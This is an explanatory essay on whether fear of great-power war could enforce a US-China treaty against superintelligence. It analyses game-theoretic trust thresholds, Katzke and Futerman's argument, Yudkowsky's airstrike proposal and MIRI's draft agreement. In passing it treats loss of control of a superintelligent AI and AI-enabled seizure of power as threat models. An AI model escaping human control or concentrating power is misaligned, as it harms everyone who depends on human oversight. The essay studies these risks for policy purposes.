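# Can Fear of War Between Great Powers Enforce a Treaty Against Superintelligence?

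## What it means to enforce a treaty on superintelligence

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Under a treaty against it, states would agree not to build it and to prevent companies on their territory from doing so. The two states that matter most are the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers. People who favour such a treaty disagree about how to enforce it, meaning how to keep a government from breaking it once that government thinks it could gain by cheating.

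Some strategists expect ASI to bring a decisive military advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could no longer defend themselves or deter the leader. They reason that the owner of a system that outperforms human scientists can run thousands of copies of it day and night, and so might compress years of weapons research into months. Some copies could work on better AI, which would widen the lead. Nuclear weapons protect a country only as long as enough of them would survive a first strike and reach their targets. If ASI let its owner track submarines and mobile launchers, break into command networks and shoot down most of the remaining missiles, the other side's arsenal would no longer deter an attack. All of these steps are forecasts, and the last is probably the least certain, since sensors and interceptors take time to manufacture however quickly a machine designs them.

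Fear of losing control also gives countries a reason not to race to ASI. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and a country that won the race and then lost control of its ASI would gain nothing by winning.

A ban on "building superintelligence" is hard to enforce because inspectors cannot look for something that does not exist yet, and once it exists the ban has failed. A workable treaty would have to forbid earlier steps that outsiders can observe or count, such as training an AI system with more than a set amount of computing power, or running large clusters of advanced chips outside an agreed register. It might also forbid certain lines of research, which are much harder to observe. These limits determine what counts as a breach (any violation of the treaty, open or secret). They also affect the breakout time, which is the time between the start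 of a breach and the point at which others can no longer stop it. Lower limits give others more warning but rule out more ordinary AI work.

### Treaties without police

Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but no comparable authority can enforce a treaty on the United States and China. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but both countries are among its five permanent members, each of which can veto such a resolution. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and if the loser ignores the judgment, the winner must turn to the Security Council.

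International law mostly gives a wronged party the right to stop complying too. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one side of a two-party treaty entitles the other to suspend or end the agreement. This can hurt a state that cheats on a trade deal, because it loses access to a market, but it may do very little harm to a state that cheats on a ban on ASI. If a state withdraws after discovering that its rival has a year's head start, it regains only the freedom to develop ASI itself, starting a year behind.

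Agreements between great powers therefore have to be largely self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps them out of its own interest, with no outside authority to compel it. A government may comply because it does not want the forbidden thing in the first place, because it values the other side's restraint more than its own freedom, or because it fears what the other side would do if it broke the agreement.

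### Verification, enforcement and direct intervention

Verification, enforcement and direct intervention can succeed or fail separately, though debates about AI treaties often fail to distinguish them. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping the treaty. Enforcement is whatever makes breaking the treaty worse for a party than keeping it, from sanctions to the use of force. Direct intervention is physical or digital action that stops another state's AI project, such as sabotage, seizure or a strike.

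The history of nuclear weapons shows that detecting a treaty violation and intervening against a weapons program can happen without each other. Inspections worked in 1992, when the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the inspectors' samples. North Korea nevertheless left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, because other states did not respond strongly enough to stop it. In 1981, by contrast, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though the same agency was inspecting the site and had reported no breach.

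A treaty could in principle have strong verification and no provision for force, and some proposals rely on inspection and trade pressure instead. A treaty could also combine weak verification with severe threats, which is more dangerous because the parties would be making decisions about war on poor information.

### Deterrence, and two meanings of "without intervention"

Deterrence is preventing an act by making the other side expect that it will do them more harm than good, or that it will fail. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished these two kinds of deterrence around 1960. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens to retaliate, for example by cutting off trade with a rival that builds ASI, or by attacking it. In deterrence by denial, the state threatens to make the act itself fail, for example by wrecking the data centre if the rival starts building ASI, so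 that the rival gains nothing from the money it spent.

Threats of punishment and threats of denial work only if the deterred government believes different things. Punishment comes after the breach, when carrying it out may bring the punisher no benefit and considerable danger, so the government may doubt that the punisher will act. With denial, the doubt is more often about whether the threatening state can find the project and disable it. A missile strike on a data centre would combine denial and punishment, because it would destroy the project and might also start a war.

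A state doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, because the other side believes it and doesn't break the treaty. To make the threat believable, the state usually has to do something beforehand, such as draw up plans, announce a red line (an act that will trigger a response), or move forces into range.

The claim that a treaty could hold "without direct intervention" can mean two things. It can mean that governments never have to strike an illegal AI project because everyone knows they have the plans and forces ready to do so. Or it can mean that the treaty holds without any preparation to intervene, with no strike plans, no declared red line and no units assigned to the job. The first claim does little more than describe successful deterrence. The second is much stronger, and evidence for the first does not support it. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union never fought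 each other directly, but they kept thousands of nuclear warheads ready for use for four decades.

In an intermediate case, a government thinking of breaking the treaty might fear a war that no one had specifically threatened. Great powers own missiles and cyber units for reasons other than enforcing the treaty, and crises between them can escalate in ways nobody planned. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that fear of conflict could be enough enforcement, a view that is easiest to assess with all of these readings in mind.

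### When a threat is enough

Simple arithmetic helps show what the disagreement is about. Suppose a state is deciding whether to break the treaty. Let G be what it gains if nobody stops the breach, and L what it loses if the breach leads to conflict. Let d be the chance that others detect the breach before the breakout point, and r the chance that they respond with force if they do detect it by then.

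The chance that cheating ends in conflict is then d × r. With that probability the state loses L, and otherwise it gains G. If keeping the treaty counts as zero, cheating has an average value of

(1 − d × r) × G − d × r × L.

The state holds back when this is negative, and rearranging gives the condition

d × r > G / (G + L).

If G = 10 and L = 40, the right-hand side is 10/50, so the chance of conflict must exceed 0.2. The units don't matter because the result depends only on the ratio of G to L. If others have a 0.4 chance (d) of detecting the breach in time, r must exceed 0.5, meaning the cheating state must think a forceful response to a detected breach is more likely than not. If d is 0.8, r only has to exceed 0.25.

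Better detection can thus make up for weaker resolve, but resolve can make up for poor detection only to a limited extent. If G rises to 40 in the same example, the threshold becomes 0.5. With d still at 0.4, even a response that everyone regards as certain will not deter, because r cannot exceed 1.

Under this condition, pure denial requires a high chance of finding and stopping a violator. If the only consequence of discovery is a wrecked project, L shrinks to the wasted money and time. If that loss is 2 and the gain is 10, the chance of being found and stopped must exceed 10/12, or about 0.83.

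Mistrust alone can undo a deterrent that would otherwise hold. The calculation above values keeping the treaty at zero, which is right only if the state trusts the others to keep it too. If the state suspects them of cheating and expects to lose K by staying in the treaty, the threshold rises to (G + K) / (G + L). With K = 10 and the original figures, the threshold doubles to 0.4, and at d = 0.4 even a certain response is not enough to deter the state.

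Each term is in dispute. Those who expect a decisive military advantage put G very high, while those who expect loss of control put it low or below zero, and a government that agreed with the second group would need no threat to deter it. L depends on whether a clash over a data centre would stay limited or turn nuclear. Estimates of d depend on how well a state could hide chips and training runs, and on the breakout time. The value of r is disputed because it is unclear whether any government would risk war with a nuclear power over a computer program that had not yet done any harm. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Deterrence also depends on how the leaders of the tempted state estimate them, which outsiders can only guess at.

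### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No treaty against building superintelligence exists as of early December 2026. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the September summit in Washington between President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue's name is rather misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used "artificial intelligence".

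The incident channel is still poorly defined. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that by mid-November neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A working channel might keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it would do little to raise d, because a cheating government would be very unlikely to report itself.

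Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), an account of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's 10 November speech. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

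Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation at the same gathering of Pacific leaders. The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit how capable the AI may become. In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten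 China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

Britain has proposed something broader. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain would seek to conclude during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

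- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham says he is worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is close to the worry behind proposals for an ASI ban. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But the announcement includes no limit on AI capability and no penalty for a state that ignores the compact. Independent checks on developers could become a first step toward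 verification if governments agreed to let foreign experts in.

The institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are to meet for the fourth time this year. Trump had said by 5 December that Xi would attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Burnham's plan already faces an obstacle at the G20, because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI.

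## The view that fear of war is enforcement enough

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford argue that the United States should not race China to ASI. A month before the paper appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China had called for a crash programme to acquire human-level AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. The paper discusses enforcing a treaty in only three paragraphs near the end, but those paragraphs depend on nearly all of its earlier argument.

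### Two borrowed assumptions

The paper is an internal critique. Katzke and Futerman grant two premises held by people who favour racing, without trying to show that either is true, and argue that a different conclusion follows.

The first is that ASI would give a decisive military advantage to whichever state built it first. This is a demanding claim, as they point out. AI would have to improve very suddenly around the level of ASI, because if progress were gradual, other states could keep up with their own projects or see the danger coming and interfere. ASI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

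The second premise is that governments are fairly rational, understand what ASI could do, and put their own survival first. Scholars of international relations call this view defensive realism. Advocates of racing need this premise too. They usually argue that America must build ASI to protect itself, and a government that didn't understand the stakes would have no reason to hurry.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would be extremely dangerous if both premises hold. It could start a war between great powers or end in loss of control, and an ASI able to defeat any army would be the worst possible system to lose control of. Even an ASI that obeyed its owners could destroy American democracy, since the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as a foreign state. Loss of control and the threat to democracy would make ASI unattractive even to a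 country with no rivals, whereas the danger of war depends on what other governments would do.

### Why a rival would risk war

Suppose Chinese leaders learn that an American ASI project is close to success. Under the first premise, China's nuclear weapons will soon stop protecting it. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 joint US-Soviet statement that tied stability to weapons able to survive a first strike, and they note that Chinese strategists also see mutual vulnerability as the basis of stability. ASI would end that vulnerability for the United States but not for China. If the advantage were decisive, China could no longer deter the United States once the project succeeded, so any attack would have to come before the ASI was finished.

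Katzke and Futerman answer the objection that attacking the United States would be suicidal by arguing that the attack could be limited, using cyber weapons, conventional missiles or perhaps small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. Both governments would want to avoid an all-out nuclear exchange, so Chinese leaders might expect Washington to hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that they saw a 20% chance that a strike would end in nuclear war and a 60% chance that doing nothing would leave them defenceless. If they thought the two outcomes equally bad, the strike would be the safer choice. In a shorter version of the argument, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Katzke and Futerman write that China would have to "accept permanent subordination to US power, or take military action".

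China might try to steal the technology instead. If it succeeded, the American lead would shrink and the race would have achieved little. If American security prevented theft, China would have more reason to attack, and a project concentrated in a few guarded sites would be easier to hit.

Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which an American project would not run a serious risk of war:

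- Its nuclear-armed rivals have not realised what ASI could do. In that case they aren't racing, and the United States has no race to win.
- The United States can mislead its rivals about how far it has got. They think this unlikely, because so large a project would leave traces in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race that an attack isn't worth the risk. This takes a very close race, in which neither side has any lead to spend on safety.

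These conditions describe a race without a treaty. A treaty would make two of them harder to meet, which strengthens the argument, although the paper doesn't develop the point. A government that has signed a ban on ASI presumably knows why ASI matters. If it has kept the ban, it has no project of its own and can hardly expect to win. The remaining condition is secrecy. A state that wanted to cheat would have to believe it could hide the breach until the breakout point, and otherwise it should expect a response.

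### The case against airstrikes

Katzke and Futerman do not think a treaty against ASI needs strong enforcement mechanisms. Some people who want a treaty, including the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023, say that governments must be willing to bomb a data centre that violates it. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country building ASI would probably end up in conflict with its rivals. But they write that a race would be so dangerous for everyone that, once political leaders commonly understood this, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough".

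The claim is cautious ("may be"), and it depends on a shared understanding that leaders do not have today. They also argue from game theory that enforcement would probably be unnecessary, because no state would have an interest in building ASI if it had even limited trust that others were not building it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues later built a formal model of the choice in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), and they credit the earlier paper with helping to shift the debate from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma.

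### How much trust the treaty needs

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best but will break the agreement if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman take the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains it with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, the meal they all prefer. If one runs off after a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others go hungry. Nobody wants to run off, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will has good reason to go first.

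With the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman choose, a state deciding whether to keep a treaty would get the following:

| | Rival keeps the treaty | Rival breaks the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps the treaty** | 10 | 0 |
| **State breaks the treaty** | 2 | 1 |

Their printed table gives this game only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player, whose choices run across the top. The first number usually belongs to the row player. Read that way, the table gives the lone breaker 0 and its victim 2, so keeping the treaty is best whatever the rival does, and there is no dilemma. Their text makes it clear that they mean the game shown here.

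Let p be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that its rival will comply. Keeping the treaty is then worth 10p on average. Breaking it is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), which comes to 1 + p. Keeping the treaty is better when

10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

So a state should comply even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, as long as it puts the rival's chance of complying above about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They add that less trust is needed as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing grows. That is correct if the other payoffs stay the same. If the payoff for mutual restraint is 20, for example, the threshold falls to 1/19, or about 5%. They even suggest that two governments that regarded each other as rational might need inspections mainly at the start, because trust would build as each watched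 the other comply.

The result is much less comfortable if cheating pays better. Call the lone breaker's payoff T. The state should now comply only if

p > 1 / (11 − T).

With T at 2, the threshold is again 1/9. If T rises to 9, the threshold is 1/2, so the state must think its rival at least as likely to comply as to cheat. At 10, a state certain that its rival will comply does equally well by complying or cheating. Above 10, the state would rather cheat even if it knew its rival would comply, and the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate T. They argue in words for the order of the outcomes and choose 2 to illustrate it.

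Other opponents of racing have put T higher. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent the case for racing with a payoff of 4 for a lone racer and 3 for mutual restraint. They then argue that victory is worth less than its advocates think, and cut the 4 to 3. They ask readers to look at the order of the outcomes rather than the exact numbers, but the revised order still favors racing. A state does equally well whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and does better by racing (1 against 0) if its rival races. It should therefore race unless it is completely certain that its rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look to deterrence and cooperation to change this, whereas Katzke and Futerman think the incentives are already nearly good enough.

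### Two arguments in one

The case against enforcement combines two arguments. They are easiest to separate by asking what a country that broke the treaty alone would get if nobody would ever fight to stop it.

In one argument, the answer is still less than 10, because leaders expect that they would lose control of ASI or that whoever ran it would seize power at home. They therefore don't want it even if they could have it unopposed. Governments would then need only to reassure each other, with no need for enforcement, and fear of war would be a further reason to do what they already prefer. The stag hunt fits this argument well, since the hunters don't stay at their posts out of fear that the others will shoot them.

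In the other argument a state is tempted. Its leaders trust their engineers, expect to control what they build, and value supremacy more than a world in which nobody has ASI. Only the prospect of war holds them back. Say that ASI built unopposed is worth 15 to them, that war is worth 0 (as bad as being the victim of a rival's breach), and that building leads to war with probability w. The lone breaker's payoff is then

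T = 15 × (1 − w).

T falls below 10 only if w exceeds 1/3. If w is 0.4, T is 9, and the state must still think its rival is at least as likely to comply as to cheat. For T to fall to 2, the value in the paper's table, the chance of war must be almost 87%.

The chance of war here is d × r from the earlier calculation, the chance of timely detection multiplied by the chance of a forceful response. If d is 0.5, r must exceed 2/3 to bring T below 10. But r depends on whether the rival has prepared weapons or cyber tools that can reach and disable the data centre, and whether its leaders would order their use. If the tempted state believes that any of this is missing, r falls towards zero, T rises back towards 15, and the treaty fails however much trust there is.

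The second argument therefore works only if the threat is credible, which requires somebody to be ready to intervene. The threat may not need a clause in the treaty, or even a specific plan, if the forces that great powers keep for other reasons are frightening enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that provides for force, acknowledges in its notes that an agreement could leave such threats implicit, as similar agreements often do. The draft makes them explicit partly to deter governments that wrongly see a recklessly built ASI as beneficial, which are the tempted governments in the second argument.

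One strength of fear of war as a deterrent is that if states believe ASI would bring a decisive advantage, the belief that tempts one of them to build it also gives its rivals a strong reason to fight before they lose everything. Barnett (2026) makes a related argument in *The Closing Window*, that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using force, but those worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce a ban on others.

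That is plausible for the leaders who sign the treaty, but less so for whoever is in office ten years later. Jervis observes that decision makers cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to the policy they now prefer. A new government might be more tempted to break the treaty than the one that signed it, or less willing to fight.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Katzke and Futerman on preventive war but doubt that anyone would attack a nuclear power over a computing project. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss ASI as science fiction. They think a government might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. A would-be cheat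 who agreed with them would see little risk of attack in the early months of a breach, when a strike would be most likely to work.

The beliefs have to be shared as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a related scheme, in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage, works only if the main governments already believe in it. The same is true of fear of war, because even a rival fully determined to attack won't deter a government that hasn't understood why the rival would do so.

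### Can anything change the payoffs?

One passage in *The Manhattan Trap* seems to rule out the second argument. Katzke and Futerman consider whether states could secure cooperation with a commitment device, a step that leaves a state worse off if it breaks its word. A public promise does this weakly, by putting the state's reputation at risk. They conclude that "no realistic commitment" between states could change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. They say verification doesn't change the payoffs either and only lets each side see what the other is doing.

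But a threat of war is meant to lower the payoff from breaking the treaty. If no commitment can lower that payoff, a commitment to attack can't either, and the treaty has to depend on the first argument alone.

They probably intend a more generous reading of the passage. Their example is a state that binds itself and loses reputation if it breaks its word. That loss is trivial next to survival, unlike the damage from an attack. In their account, the rival also doesn't need to commit itself, because it would attack out of its own interest once it saw what was coming. The danger of war would then be part of the payoffs from the start, so no promise would be needed to create it.

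This removes the contradiction, but it shows how little we can learn about war from the payoff table. The table doesn't include attacking as an option. A state that discovers a breach can only keep complying, for a payoff of 0, or start building too, for a payoff of 1. If the table accounts for the danger of war at all, it must already be included in the payoffs of 1 and 2, along with the danger of losing control and the danger to democracy. Someone who thinks the rival would never attack has to remove the danger of war from those payoffs, and the paper gives no way to know whether the 2 would then become 3 or 15.

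### A state that builds anyway

The other awkward passage is an example Katzke and Futerman give just before they introduce the trust dilemma. In it, the United States is on the verge of building ASI and is 90% confident of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese supremacy. The United States considers these equally bad. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20% risk, so a state that puts survival first will build.

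They use the example to show that a government can care about survival above all else and still risk everyone's. They answer that both countries would prefer that neither builds, and that a state won't build if it believes its rival won't. That is true, but the example also shows how strong that belief may have to be.

On the scale of the payoff table, suppose survival is worth 10 and the worst outcome 0. Mutual restraint is then worth 10, and being the victim is worth 0. Building is worth 9 whatever China intends, because the United States would finish first and has a 90% chance of keeping control. This is still a trust dilemma, since mutual restraint is worth more than building. But the United States should now wait only if 10p > 9, where p is the probability that China also waits, so it must be more than 90% sure that China will. In the example it is 80% sure, so it builds, even though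 that is about seven times the trust that the payoff table requires.

Jervis uses the stag hunt to explain why. A hunter who will starve if he goes without food that day is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. In the paper's table, racing is almost as bad as being the victim, so a state loses little by trusting its rival, whereas in the example racing is almost as good as peace and misplaced trust is fatal. Leaders who believe in a decisive advantage and are confident in their own engineers will see their position as closer to the example than to the table.

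The example leaves out fear of war, which could change the answer. Suppose that building would provoke a war with probability w, and that the war would be as bad as the other disasters. The United States then survives with probability 0.9 × (1 − w) if it builds and 0.8 if it waits, so waiting is better once w is above 1/9, or about 11%. (The fraction matches the earlier trust threshold only by coincidence.) That is a low threshold, and a government in this position might well believe the risk of war is that high. China would also fear war. If that fear reduced the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10%, the United States would wait even if it expected no attack on itself.

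This is the best support in the paper for "enforcement enough", and it supports only the second argument. The state in the example wants to build but doesn't because it believes somebody would attack.

Being ready to intervene would also make waiting safer. If the United States thought it could stop half of all Chinese attempts without starting a catastrophic war, the risk of waiting would fall from 20% to 10%, the same as the risk of building. At the end of the AI Frontiers version, Katzke and Futerman urge President Trump to take "a strong stand against any attempt to develop ASI, at home and abroad". They don't explain what this would involve abroad. If it includes the ability to stop a Chinese project, they are closer to the advocates of airstrikes than their rejection of that view suggests.

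## The view that readiness to use force must be written into the treaty

The call for airstrikes that Katzke and Futerman reject comes from a March 2023 TIME article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, with no end date and no exception for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement started building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should announce that they would run some risk of nuclear war to stop it.

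Some people took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In a note he added two days later, Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional attacks, to which the other side might respond with nuclear weapons. He opposed using nuclear weapons first.

### Why say it in advance?

In his note, Yudkowsky also explains why governments should announce the threat. Suppose Russia stays outside the agreement and plans a large chip cluster. It vows to answer any attack on the cluster with nuclear weapons, expecting this to deter the United States, Britain and China. But those three believe the cluster could kill their entire populations, so they attack anyway, and a nuclear war follows because Russia misjudged them. Yudkowsky argues that a plain warning could have prevented the war. He thinks the warning would matter even if the three governments were wrong about AI, because Russia would still need to know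 how they would act.

He blames both world wars on a lack of clarity. That is more convincing for 1914, when German leaders hoped until very late that Britain would stay neutral, than for 1939. Britain and France publicly promised in March 1939 to defend Poland, but Hitler still invaded it in September.

Yudkowsky also has a moral reason for being explicit. An effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war, and he thinks people who propose such a treaty should admit this so that others can judge whether it is worth the harm.

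In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that ASI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that leaders who understood this would want to join a treaty and help enforce it. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die. They think people who expect a country to cheat are imagining a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that such a leader might gamble, but think the real odds are far worse.

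The argument works even if the leader doesn't share their near-certainty of disaster. On the scale used earlier, a world without ASI is worth 10 to a tempted government, supremacy is worth 15 and disaster 0. At a 5% risk of disaster, building ASI unopposed is worth 0.95 × 15, or 14.25, which is more than the 10 from holding back, so the leader builds. Without any threat, the leader would hold back only if the risk seemed greater than one in three. Below that, some other deterrent is needed, and at a 5% risk of disaster the chance of war would have to be about 30%.

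Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a coalition to deter leaders who remain unconvinced. In their example, the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all believe that their own survival depends on nobody building ASI, and are "crystal clear" that they will act in self-defence. They write that even a leader who disagreed probably wouldn't want to test that coalition. This is plausible, but every great power in the example is already on the same side. If a reckless leader held power in Washington or Beijing, the coalition would lose one of its two strongest members and the others would face that country's nuclear arsenal.

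MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a less united world, in which one of the two powers is fairly sure that ASI would kill everyone and the other only has serious doubts. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. It argues that deterrence won't be enough because some powerful actors want ASI too much, so the coalition must make ASI impossible to build. But the wartime allies were fighting an outside enemy, while the United States and China would be uniting against something they themselves are best placed to build.

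### From a question to an airstrike

MIRI published its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in the same month as *The Coalition*. An Executive Council governs the agreement and decides by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that they may remain the only ones. A technical body under the Council does the monitoring. The draft limits the computing power anyone may use for training and moves most AI chips into declared sites, where they are also easier to disable.

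A country that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused government must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, other countries may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

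If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware.

Article XII allows any member to take such action on "credible evidence" that a state or private group is trying to build ASI or is about to start. The target need not have signed the agreement. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run over the limit is aimed at building ASI. The limit is low enough that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. A state could therefore fall under Article XII for something that was routine in 2025, though an attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

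Other restrictions apply as well:

- Except in an emergency, a state must first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the attack to take territory or resources or to change a government.
- It must explain publicly, as soon as security permits, why it is acting, what it is targeting and what would make it stop.
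- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, once the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or once the attacking state itself decides that the threat has passed.

In return, the other members, including the target if it has signed, promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation and not to retaliate. The Council reviews every attack afterwards and can penalise a member that misused the article.

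The drafters call deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences of a breach. Writing the threat down also lets them limit it. Without Article XII, a frightened government could still bomb a rival's data centre, but countries would not have agreed on what justifies an attack or when it must end.

The article is a weaker threat than it looks, though, because it permits states to act without obliging any of them to. A government thinking of cheating would presumably already know that others might attack it. In the first numerical example, with a 0.4 chance of timely detection, the treaty held only if the would-be cheat put the chance of a forceful response above 0.5. A clause would save the treaty if it raised that estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, but not if it raised it from 0.1 to 0.2. The article could raise the estimate somewhat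 by showing that governments had discussed an attack and agreed on what would justify one.

### What an accused great power can block

The United States and China would each vote on accusations against itself, since no rule in the draft makes a Council member stand aside.

| Step | Who decides | Can the accused power block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any member | No, though it can give an empty answer |
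| Challenge inspection | Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Finding of a violation | Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Another member's own trade sanctions | That member | No |
| Cyberattack or airstrike | The attacking member | No |
| Review of the attack | Council, by consensus | Yes, and so can the attacker |

China could thus veto an inspection of a Chinese site but not an American airstrike on it, which makes the agreement easiest to obstruct while a peaceful resolution is still possible.

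The drafters model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, so the accused country cannot block it alone. MIRI's earlier version had no national veto either. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the book's website in September 2025, has a 15-member council that approves inspections by simple majority. Its version of *Article XII* also requires the council to report on every attack to a conference of all the members. The drafters gave this up in the November draft to reflect what they call "underlying geopolitical realities". They are probably right that neither power would sign a treaty that let a majority of other countries send inspectors into its military sites, but a treaty with a national veto is less able to catch either power breaking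 it.

A veto would be informative if innocent countries rarely used it. Suppose American intelligence officers think there is a 10% chance that an illegal cluster is hidden at a Chinese site, and are sure that China would veto an inspection if it were. If China would also veto half of all inspections of innocent sites, to protect ordinary military secrets, a veto raises their estimate only to about 18%. If it would veto only 5% of those inspections, the estimate rises to about 69%. The draft doesn't treat a veto as a violation, or even as grounds for suspicion. A custom of accepting inspections would make a refusal much stronger evidence of cheating, but the two countries would have to establish that custom themselves.

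The drafters rely mainly on independent verification to address mistrust between the United States and China. Each country would use its own intelligence services to check on the other, and the technical body would have to pass both of them everything it learned. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in person any training run large enough to need monitoring. The draft also promises protection and asylum to whistleblowers. At declared sites, then, neither country would depend much on challenge inspections. The veto matters most for hidden sites. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), one of the drafters, worries that both powers might set aside some chips and scientists for secret projects before monitoring begins.

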